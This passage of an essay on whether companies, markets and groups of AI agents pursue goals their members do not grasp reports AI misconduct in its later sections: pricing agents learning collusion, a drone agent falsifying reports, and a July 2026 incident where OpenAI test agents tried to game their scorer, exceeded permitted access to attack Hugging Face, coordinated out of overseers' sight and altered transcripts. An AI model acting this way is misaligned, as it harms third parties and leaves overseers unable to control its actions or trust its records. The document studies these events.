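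Gopnik also asked why the present should be a turning point, when the pottery manufacturer Josiah Wedgwood was already setting policies for his workers and monitoring them in the 1780s. Hillis answered that by "now" he meant the whole period since the railway and the telegraph. That definition removes much of their disagreement, but also the suggestion that something new has just happened. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths offered a better reason for concern. A company may have the same objective as its predecessors but pursue it more effectively, and this can bring out harmful consequences that nobody noticed while companies were bad at it.

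Gopnik's evidence is encouraging about alignment, meaning whether companies and states serve people, but it has little bearing on whether people understand them. A sheepdog may live very well on a farm whose bank loan it knows nothing about. People can also understand a system's goal without being well served by it, as the workers in Lloyd's factories presumably knew that the owner wanted to make money.

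### Whether organisations are superintelligent

A company far more intelligent than its members might have aims that they could not follow. Whether any company counts as superintelligent depends partly on how the word is defined. The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research uses it broadly. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a November 2025 talk at Harvard in which he said that superintelligence is already all around us. He gave companies, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they have abilities that individuals lack. By this standard, an ant colony is superintelligent compared with an ant.

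The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets the bar higher. His book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises:

- speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster
- collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best on tasks that they can split up
- quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

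Companies come closest to collective superintelligence, but according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, Bostrom reserves the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any human group today. The article says a company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

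Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, makes a similar case in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He grants that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 could have done little better than let its strongest player choose the moves, and it would have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov likewise won a chess game against members of the public who voted on their moves. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing an airliner, and that companies often seem worse at it than their own chief executives.

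He points out that people can often see a better way for a company to reach its aims than the one it has chosen, so they must understand those aims. He also points out that companies pursue even their own survival rather weakly. Executives may be lazy, or may turn down a profitable plan because they could go to prison for it, and employees will not go to any lengths to save the firm. A company therefore passes the blocked-route test only as long as the people who would have to find the new route are willing to look for it.

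The psychiatrist Scott Alexander partly accepts the comparison between companies and AI. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), he calls both non-human optimisers. He was replying to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had argued that fears of AI are really fears of capitalism. Alexander objects that a resemblance between the two cannot show that AI is harmless, just as the resemblance between stars and fusion power plants cannot show that nobody will ever build a fusion plant. He also notes that the people at Facebook know their users value friendships away from the screen, but the company has no incentive to act on this knowledge. In that example the members understand more than the company acts on, which is the reverse of the ants' position.

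Weyl's own example, the Kaizen system, supports this. Under this system, which Japanese manufacturers adopted after the Second World War, factory workers received selected information about the whole production process and used it to improve their own step. Weyl said that nobody can teach every worker everything about making a car, so managers have to judge what matters most. The workers' ignorance came from limited time to learn, and a little well-chosen information reduced it.

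Of Bostrom's three forms, quality superintelligence would be the most likely to put a system's goals beyond human understanding, and it is the form that companies show the least sign of. But Bostrom thinks each form could eventually produce the others, so a sufficiently capable collective might build minds better than those of its members. Most of Yudkowsky's reasons for reassurance depend on companies being made of people, so they would be weaker for a firm that had replaced most of its staff with AI.

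## Markets run by algorithms: the 2010 flash crash and learned price collusion

A market has no directors, minutes or stated purpose, the things that usually let somebody inside a company say what it is trying to do. People trade for their own reasons, and computer programs now place many of the orders and set many of the prices. One afternoon in May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, and regulators took almost five months to publish a full explanation. Economists have since found that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to.

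### Hayek on order without a purpose

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that markets work well partly because nobody in them has to understand the whole. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) imagined that tin has become scarce, either because a source of supply has gone or somebody has found a new use for it. The price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin or switch to substitutes. Most of them never learn why tin became scarce, and they don't need to know in order to respond correctly. Hayek wrote that people guided by prices "usually do not know why they are made to do what they do".

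Their ignorance is mostly about particulars. In a later essay, *Kinds of Order in Society*, Hayek described the market as adapting to circumstances that no single person can know completely, but he thought people could work out the principles behind it. An economist can say that factories will use less tin, even though she cannot say which factory will give it up.

Hayek also denied that a market has a purpose. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he wrote that a household, a farm or a firm divides its resources among its aims according to one plan that ranks them, while a market has no such ranking. It serves the separate aims of everybody in it, and people sometimes contribute to aims they would disapprove of if they knew about them. He reasoned that because no outside agency created this kind of order, it can have no purpose.

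This argument shows only that nobody gave the market a purpose. The market could still have a system-level goal, as an ant colony does without anyone having assigned it one. Hayek himself allowed that the members of such an order may act in ways that tend to preserve or restore it, though he preferred to call this a function. By the blocked-route test, the tin market has a modest goal that any economics student could state, which is to keep supply in line with demand. If one mine closes, other mines produce more or manufacturers find substitutes, and supply and demand come back into line. Commuters even out the crossing times on a city's bridges in much the same way.

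Hayek explained this self-correction as negative feedback, in which people respond to the gap between what they expected and what happened, and their responses make the gap smaller. He added that this works only if current prices give some indication of future prices. On 6 May 2010, prices stopped giving that indication for several minutes.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US futures and share markets, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Much of the report concerns the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

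Prices had been falling all day because of the European debt crisis. By 2.30 pm in New York, the Dow Jones share index was down about 2.5 per cent, and the value of buy orders in the E-Mini market had fallen by more than half since the morning.

At 2.32 a fund company started to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further losses. It used a program set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. The sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this kind, the company had used people as well as programs, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

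The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions for long. Once they had built up about 3,300 contracts between them, they started to sell. Between 2.41 and 2.44 p.m. they cut their holdings by about 2,000 contracts, but they traded nearly 140,000 to do so, many of them with one another.

Trading among high-frequency traders made the fund's program sell faster, because the program used trading volume to gauge how much the market could absorb. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, although no new buyer has arrived.

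In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By then the E-Mini had fallen more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. Buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

At 2.45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, while the fund's program kept selling until about 2.51.

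Trading in individual shares also broke down. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically because prices were moving so fast, and some firms withdrew from the market altogether. The only remaining offers for certain shares were stub quotes, which are placeholder prices of a cent or of $100,000 that dealers post when they don't want to trade. Between 2.40 and 3.00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier value. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3 pm most shares were back at sensible prices.

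### Disagreement about the cause

Regulators published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash (SEC, 2010). The collapse had lasted a few minutes, and the final findings are dated 30 September, 147 days later.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, replied that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of that day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was selling. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a program set to sell 9 per cent of volume will stay near 9 per cent however much damage it does, and because the volume included contracts that high-frequency traders were passing among themselves.

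In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined what high-frequency traders did during the crash. In a 2014 version of the paper, they concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants when everybody wanted to trade at once. For the final version, they compared records of individual transactions on Thursday 6 May with those from the previous three days. The high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell on Thursday, and was the same as in Wednesday's orderly market.

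In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. US authorities accused him of spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel so that other traders would misjudge supply or demand. According to the CFTC, he had kept close to $200 million of such sell orders in the E-Mini market during the two hours before the crash. The 2010 findings had not mentioned him. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

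The prosecution established that Sarao had been deceiving the market that afternoon, but not that he had caused the crash. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) found it highly unlikely that his orders could have caused it. They thought nervous trading conditions and one large, badly executed sale were enough to do so.

### Price moves too fast for people

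The flash crash was slow by the standards of the programs involved. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) looked for much shorter crashes and spikes in US share prices between 2006 and 2011. They found 18,520 cases in which a price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds. For comparison, they noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realise that her king is in trouble.

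Johnson and colleagues found that extreme events became much more common at durations too short for a person to react. They interpreted this as a change from a market of people and machines to one in which only machines interact. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) offers a plainer explanation for many small crashes. US rules let a trader send one large order to several exchanges at once, and such an order can use up all the offers near the current price in an instant. A crash too fast for people to follow might therefore be caused by a single trader who understood what she was doing.

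All of these events happened too fast for people to intervene by hand, but speed is not evidence of a goal. The flash crash clearly fails the blocked-route test. The exchange's five-second pause blocked the fall, and the price did not keep falling by another route. Some of the market's members did have goals, and the crash was a side effect of them. The fund's program kept selling after the pause because it had contracts left to sell, and high-frequency traders kept trying to hold as little as possible. If anything in the market passed the test, it was the ordinary tendency of prices to recover once people saw shares on sale for far less than they were worth.

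### How two programs learn to keep prices high

Pricing programs are a more serious candidate for a system that pursues a goal nobody chose. In tacit collusion, competing sellers keep prices high without an agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate if it charges less. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would learn to do this on their own.

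The simulated market is a duopoly, with two sellers that each use a pricing program. In each period, both programs choose one of 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the price a monopolist would charge. Simulated customers then buy more from the cheaper seller, though some prefer the other product anyway. Each program stores both prices from the previous period. It cannot send messages to its rival and is given no information about collusion.

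The programs use a method called Q-learning. Each keeps a table with an entry for every combination of last period's prices (15 × 15 = 225) and every price it could charge next, which makes 3,375 entries. An entry estimates how much profit that choice will bring, now and later. After each period, the program updates the entry that it has just used:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*π* + *δ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

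Here *s* is the pair of previous prices, *a* is the price the program chose, and *π* is the profit it earned. The last term is the highest estimate available from the new situation *s*′, and *δ* sets how much future profit counts compared with profit today. The learning rate *α* sets how far the new result shifts the old estimate. Early on, the programs often pick prices at random to learn about them. They do this less over time, and eventually they almost always choose the price with the highest estimate.

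Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with a profit index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if the sellers compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist who owned both. For example, if a seller would earn $100 a day under competition and $150 under monopoly, a profit of $140 gives an index of 0.8. Across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of experimentation, the two programs had an index between 0.7 and 0.9. Collusion weakened with more sellers, but in the main set-up the index was still 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

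High prices could also mean that the programs had failed to learn that undercutting is profitable, so the researchers tested for collusion by intervening in a trained pair. They forced one program to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period, and then let it choose freely again. Its rival responded by cutting its own price, and over several periods both prices rose back to about their earlier levels. In the great majority of cases, this punishment cost the first program more than it had gained from the cut.

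### Petrol stations in Germany

Real markets are much more complex than simulated ones, and their customers can complain about prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations must report every price change to a public authority, so the economists had a nearly complete record of prices, but they did not know which stations had bought the software.

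The economists inferred from each station's pricing whether it had adopted pricing software. A station with the software would probably change its prices more often, make smaller changes and react faster to its rivals. The economists looked for a sudden, lasting shift in these measures at each station, and counted it as an adopter if several of them shifted at about the same time.

A station might buy the software because it expects its profit margins to change, for example when a competitor is about to close. Comparing the margins of adopters with those of other stations would therefore not isolate the software's effect. Assad and colleagues instead used decisions made at each brand's headquarters. When a brand's stations across the country start to adopt the software, a given station of that brand becomes more likely to adopt it too, for reasons that probably have little to do with local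 conditions. The economists estimated the effect on margins using only this part of the variation in adoption.

Margins at stations that adopted the software rose by about 9 per cent on average, but only where they had competitors nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. Software that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations with no competitors, so this pattern suggests weaker competition. Margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit programs that need time to learn.

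But the study cannot show that the programs punished price cuts, because Assad and colleagues did not see the software or make any station undercut its rival. Two owners who bought software from the same supplier might also have received similar price recommendations from the start, without the programs learning anything about each other.

### Language models that set prices

Companies can now have a large language model set their prices. The model is already trained and takes instructions in ordinary English. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues simulated. Each model's instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Within 300 periods, the models settled on prices well above the competitive level.

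Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices considerably. A reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. The models also wrote down their plans each period, and Fish and colleagues traced part of the effect to statements in these plans about avoiding a price war. A manager who wrote either set of instructions would have had no obvious reason to think she was choosing how much the models would collude.

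Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, had language models act as sellers in simulated auctions. The sellers colluded more when they could write to one another, and some models colluded more readily than others. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that AI sellers could end up keeping prices high even without a channel for coordinating. Warnings against collusion often failed when it was still profitable and the market's rules didn't prevent it. Huang and colleagues suggest measures outside the individual agent, such as audits and market rules that make collusion unprofitable.

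Programs that trade shares may have a similar problem. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated well-informed traders that used reinforcement learning, which includes Q-learning. The traders earned more than they would have under competition. When market prices revealed enough about what the others were doing, the programs learned to punish aggressive trading. When random trading by others hid too much of this information, punishment did not work, but profits stayed high because each program had lost money on a few early attempts at aggressive trading, largely by bad luck, and had stopped trying it.

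### Doubts about the simulations

Some economists think this second mechanism explains much more of the evidence. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that prices can end up high because the programs did not experiment enough to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, let programs calculate what they would have earned at prices they did not charge, and prices came out much closer to the competitive level. A company would want its program to learn from such calculations if it could, so the high prices may partly reflect a poor choice of learning method.

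The programs are also very slow to settle, needing about 850,000 periods in a typical set-up of Calvano and colleagues. That would take more than 2,300 years for a shop that changed its prices once a day, and about eight years for a website that changed them every five minutes. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined in detail how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm.

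Companies could train their programs in a simulation before using them, but a program trained that way has learned to deal with one particular rival. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) moved trained programs into markets with new opponents, and collusion consistently broke down. It survived when the researchers restricted the strategies available to the programs, which suggests that companies might have to coordinate the design of their software before it could collude reliably.

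Language models weaken the objection about speed, since GPT-4 needed only a few hundred periods. They may also weaken the objection about unfamiliar opponents, because a language model does not learn pricing from a single rival. However, in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, the same model set both prices, and real competitors may use different models. Real markets also have new entrants, large customers who bargain, and costs that change without warning. The German study is the best evidence that something like this collusion happens outside a simulation, but it covers only the result, not the mechanism.

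### Blocking the route to high prices

The forced price cut is a good test of persistence, in Lee and McShea's sense. The researchers pushed the pair of programs away from high prices, and the pair returned to them. This does not follow trivially from ordinary profit-seeking, because programs that seek only their own profit end up competing when they use other learning methods. The high price is a property of the pair, since neither program could maintain it alone.

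Plasticity is harder to show. The programs would have to lose the ability to punish and then keep prices high by some other means. Dou and colleagues' traders still made high profits when punishment no longer worked, but this was because they fell into a separate mistake that happened to have the same effect, not because they switched methods when the first one failed. Huang and colleagues' warnings come closer to blocking a route, though only weakly, since an agent can ignore them.

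So a pair of pricing programs can have a system-level goal in a limited sense. The pair maintains high prices against a temporary disturbance, as a thermostat maintains a temperature, using a strategy that nobody programmed. The petrol stations might have such a goal too, but testing this would require changing one station's price and watching how its neighbour responds.

High prices are an easy goal to understand, and the people involved missed it for ordinary reasons. A programmer who only told her software to maximise profit may not know that it has learned to punish a rival. She is at the first grade of not understanding, because she could find out by repeating the forced price cut on her own computer. A station owner who sees his margin rise may think that he has bought good software. He is at the second grade, because he would need his competitor's records as well as his own to see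 why the margin rose. The German competition authority had the prices but not a list of which stations used the software, so a team of economists had to infer this. Regulators in its position are between the second and third grades.

People failed to understand the mechanism of the flash crash, which had no collective goal behind it. Traders understood less than the programmers of a simple duopoly. No trader could see who had placed the orders on the screen or how much of the volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Regulators could reconstruct this from records, but only with specialists and several months' work, and they still missed Sarao. The exchange's safeguard needed none of this information. It stopped trading because the price was about to move too far too fast, and a five-second pause was enough to steady the price.

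## Groups of AI agents: experiments and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

AI agents built on language models can read messages, make plans and divide up work, so a group of them can act together in many more ways than pricing programs, which can only set prices. Researchers can also run the same group hundreds of times, change one thing and read everything its members wrote, which nobody can do with a company or a state. In July 2026, a much larger group formed without anyone planning it, and about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

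These groups consist entirely of programs, and people oversee them from outside, so the cases are only indirect evidence about whether people could belong to a system whose goals they don't understand. They bear more directly on whether a group of agents can have its own goal and how easily an outsider can recognise it.

### What a group can do and what it aims at

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent goals. A group has an emergent capability if it can do something that none of its members can do alone, as when a termite colony builds a mound. A group has an emergent goal if ascribing the goal to the group helps predict what it does, even though ascribing the goal to any single member would not help predict what that member does. This definition applies Dennett's intentional stance to groups. For example, supposing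 that a termite colony wants a mound predicts the colony's behavior well, but the same supposition about one termite predicts very little.

A group can have a new capability without a new goal. One program might plan research, another predict the properties of molecules and a third work out how to make new chemicals. Hammond and colleagues warn that the three together might design dangerous compounds that none of them could design alone, but the programs might do so only because a user asked. The same researchers give moderation bots on a social network as an example of an emergent goal. Each bot tries only to increase engagement or to filter out content that users dislike, yet together they push users' political views in one direction. Under the blocked-route test, this would be a goal rather than drift only if the bots found another way to shift opinion after somebody closed the first.

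Hammond and colleagues also hold that a group's objectives supervene on its members' objectives, meaning that the group's objectives cannot change unless the members' objectives do. This allows a group to have a goal that no member has, but not one that is entirely independent of the members. Taken literally, the claim is incomplete because a group's goal, like the factory board's decision, also depends on how its members' choices are combined. Someone who tested every agent separately could miss the group's goal.

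When Hammond and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents such as those built on language models, and they called their discussion of the subject quite speculative.

### A preference that single agents do not show

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had a group of 24 language model agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents picked at random each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent remembered only its last five rounds. Its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group, and nothing rewarded the group for agreeing.

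The groups nevertheless settled on a single letter. Groups using three of the four models that Ashery and colleagues tried did so by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

Any letter would have served equally well, yet some won much more often than others. Single agents running on Meta's Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 favoured certain letters before they had played anyone. Single agents running on Llama 2 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant preference, but groups of them still favoured certain letters.

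Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M, to find out where the favourites came from. They recorded how a Llama 3.1 agent chose after every likely sequence of early rounds. With no memory of earlier rounds, the agent picked M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 choices, and the difference from 50 per cent could easily be chance. It picked M 48.7 per cent of the time in the second round and 56.3 per cent in the third.

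The agent had responded differently to mirror-image histories. After playing M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M, it chose M 85 per cent of the time. When the two letters were swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. M therefore succeeded slightly more often. Because agents nearly always stay with a letter that has just succeeded, the group's preference for M grew until every agent used it.

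The group's preference is weakly emergent in Chalmers's sense, because it is unexpected given an agent's first choice but can be worked out from the full table of responses. Testing a model once, on its own, can therefore miss a bias that appears as soon as copies of it interact.

Ashery and colleagues then tested how firmly a group keeps to its letter by taking groups that already agreed on one letter and adding agents that always played the other. The share of such agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started on Q switched to M on their own. But such a group has only one way to reach M, so it ranks about as low as a thermostat on the blocked-route test.

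Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may simply have reproduced what their training text said about such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that agents can only converge if they adapt to the letters their partners use during the game. The objection somewhat weakens the finding that the groups agree, since the training text might show that this game usually ends in agreement. It explains the preference for M less well, because the standard theory of the game treats all names alike.

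### Measuring whether agents act as a group

Agents in the naming game do best by copying one another, but copying fails in the game used in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025). Ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot see one another's numbers and don't know how many agents are playing.

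Suppose the target is 500 and the first total is 400. If all ten agents raise their numbers by 20, the total rises to 600. If they all then lower their numbers by 20, it returns to 400. To reach 500, some agents have to change their numbers while others keep theirs.

To test whether agents in this position act as a group or separately, Riedl measured their synergy, which is the information available only from the parts of a system taken together. For example, a staircase lamp may have one switch at the top and one at the bottom, where flipping either switch changes the lamp. Someone who sees only one switch cannot tell whether the lamp is on, but someone who sees both can. Each switch alone gives 0 bits of information about the lamp and the pair gives 1 bit, all of which is synergy. By contrast, two thermometers on the same wall give redundant information, because the second repeats what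 the first already shows.

One of Riedl's tests applies this idea to the group's progress over time:

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

Here *V* is the gap between the group's total and the target, *X*ₖ is based on agent *k*'s guess, and *I* is the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. If the present gap gives 0.5 bits about the next gap, and each of the ten guesses gives 0.03 bits, then *S* is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A positive score means that the present gap gives more information about the next gap than the sum of what the individual guesses give. The test can miss real synergy if the agents behave alike, because the sum then counts the same information ten times and the score may fall below zero.

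Riedl ran 600 groups of agents using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A third of the groups had plain instructions. In another third, each agent also had a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. The rest had personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

All three sets of groups showed synergy, but only when Riedl pooled the results. Tested individually, about 3.5 per cent of the groups passed at the 5 per cent level, which is no more than chance would produce. The pooled result held under several other ways of estimating synergy.

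The instruction to think about others made a clearer difference. The guesses of three agents, taken together, contained information about the group's next error only in groups given this instruction. These groups still did not solve the puzzle significantly more often than the others. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups that had both did better. This makes sense for the puzzle, since the agents must all work towards the same target without all making the same move.

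Researchers often say that a team of agents is more than the sum of its parts when the team has only outperformed a single agent. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends checking such claims with measures like Riedl's. These measures are a good test of whether agents are coordinating, but they do not detect goals. The switches on the staircase, for example, have perfect synergy but no goal. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from his results, because very simple systems can also have synergy. His agents also knew what the game was about, so the groups had no aim hidden from their members.

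### Alliances in a queue, and work that nobody takes

Huang and colleagues, whose AI sellers kept prices high, also gave groups of agents tasks unrelated to pricing. In one task, agents A, B and C queued in that order for a single processor. Each had to run a six-hour job and then a four-hour job, so together they needed 30 hours, but only 20 were available at the low price. After finishing a job, an agent could move one of the others to the front of the queue.

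In four of six trials, A used this power after its first job. It never chose B, but promoting B would have changed nothing because B was already next in line. C moved A to the front in four of the trials and B in the other two. When the power was free to use, A and C together tended to take all the cheap hours, and B could not afford to finish. In some of its recorded reasoning, A described C as an ally.

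Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which each use of the power cost $80. The alliance then lasted only until A had finished both of its jobs, and B lost out less often. In this rough blocked-route test, A and C did not look for another way to keep B out, so B's exclusion was probably a side effect of their saving money.

In another task, three agents had five rounds to divide up the three steps of a project. They knew the project would fail if any step went unclaimed. When two of the steps offered little reward for the time they took, each agent waited for another to take them, and all three runs failed. The group produced a result that no member wanted, although all of them could foresee it.

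A third experiment shows how one agent can mislead another about what they are doing together. Two simulated drones explored a grid, but only the first could see the map, and it had to report each location's value to the second. Its instructions put the team's score first and its own score second. Of its 128 reports, 72 were false, usually by a single point, which let it keep better locations for itself. The second drone was at the second grade of not understanding, since a look at the map would have exposed the lie. However, this was one member deceiving another and involved no group goal.

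These experiments ran each set-up three to eight times, so they show that such things can happen but give little evidence of how often they would.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests how well its models can break into software. In early July 2026 it started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone. This account comes mainly from two reports published on 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

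Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat, and in doing so found they could leave messages for other agents. According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) gives a higher figure than METR, with thousands of agents on the message board.

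The agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks they could not pass honestly. They soon worked out the answers the automated scorer expected, but they believed it would also check how they had found them, so they spent much of their effort trying to fool this check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had, and the days they spent on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores. Fonio's ants made a similar mistake when they cleared a path around tuna oil that none of them could carry home.

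The group had some organisation. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. Agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, to get information for the others. But agents often hindered each other. Some ignored requests to pause while others were using the same machines. A few refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

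People learned about all this in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What people learned or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board during training, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage; its repairs also wiped the earlier messages |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems |
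| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected that activity with the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI made its involvement public |

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, so it was over before OpenAI knew that its own agents had carried it out.

### One aim held by a group, or the same aim held by many copies

OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to copies of one research model that it never meant to release. Each copy had an impossible task and the same scorer to get past, so the copies would have had the same goal even if each had worked alone. Their acting together therefore doesn't show that the group had a goal of its own.

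The history of the message board fits this reading. Agents had started an earlier board in May, during training, and agents set up another after OpenAI's repairs wiped it. The agents in the July tests were new, so the second board probably came from a habit the model had learned, even though it looks like a system taking a second route after the first was blocked. OpenAI believes the habit came from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

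There is also evidence for a collective aim. The agents had different tasks, and some gave up their chance of success to help others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this. The sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds, because recruiters looked for agents that had almost run out of time or believed they had already disqualified themselves. OpenAI's finding that agents adopted one another's goals is stronger evidence. One agent had reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as permission. Someone who had read only its instructions and earlier reasoning would have expected it to stop.

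In the blocked-route test, the agents worked on several ways of fooling the scorer at once, and hundreds of them changed course when an attack on Hugging Face began to look promising. But by 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer. The group kept trying to reach a result, which is weaker evidence than reaching it repeatedly by different routes.

A more decisive test would be to remove the coordinators and see whether the other agents carried on. Something like this happened early on 12 July, when all the coordinators METR had identified for the attack stopped running. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. But a large share of the other agents stopped at about the same time, and the attack had found little useful information about the scorer, so nobody can tell which of the three caused the fall.

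The agents probably began with the same aim and made it partly collective by communicating. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the evidence is better for an emergent capability than for an emergent goal. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability could not have matched several of the group's technical achievements, even if it had run for a very long time. But each stuck agent already had the goal.

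### What people could learn from the records

The agents that joined the attack understood what they were trying to do and discussed it in their messages and written reasoning. They were wrong about the scorer, but this was a factual mistake that looking at OpenAI's code would have corrected. The agents in the naming game were more like ants, because they did not know that they belonged to a group, let alone that it favoured M.

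OpenAI's staff started at the second grade of not understanding, because the records existed but the people responsible for security in early July did not realise what the messages meant. Another team had seen signs of the messages in May. Specialists were needed to work out the details. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. They analysed these with roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and they describe the AI agents that did much of the reading as often unreliable. Until their third visit, the investigators thought the coordinator's name referred to a stage of a project.

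The records were also not entirely trustworthy, because agents had altered entries in at least 96 of the transcripts. The alterations METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

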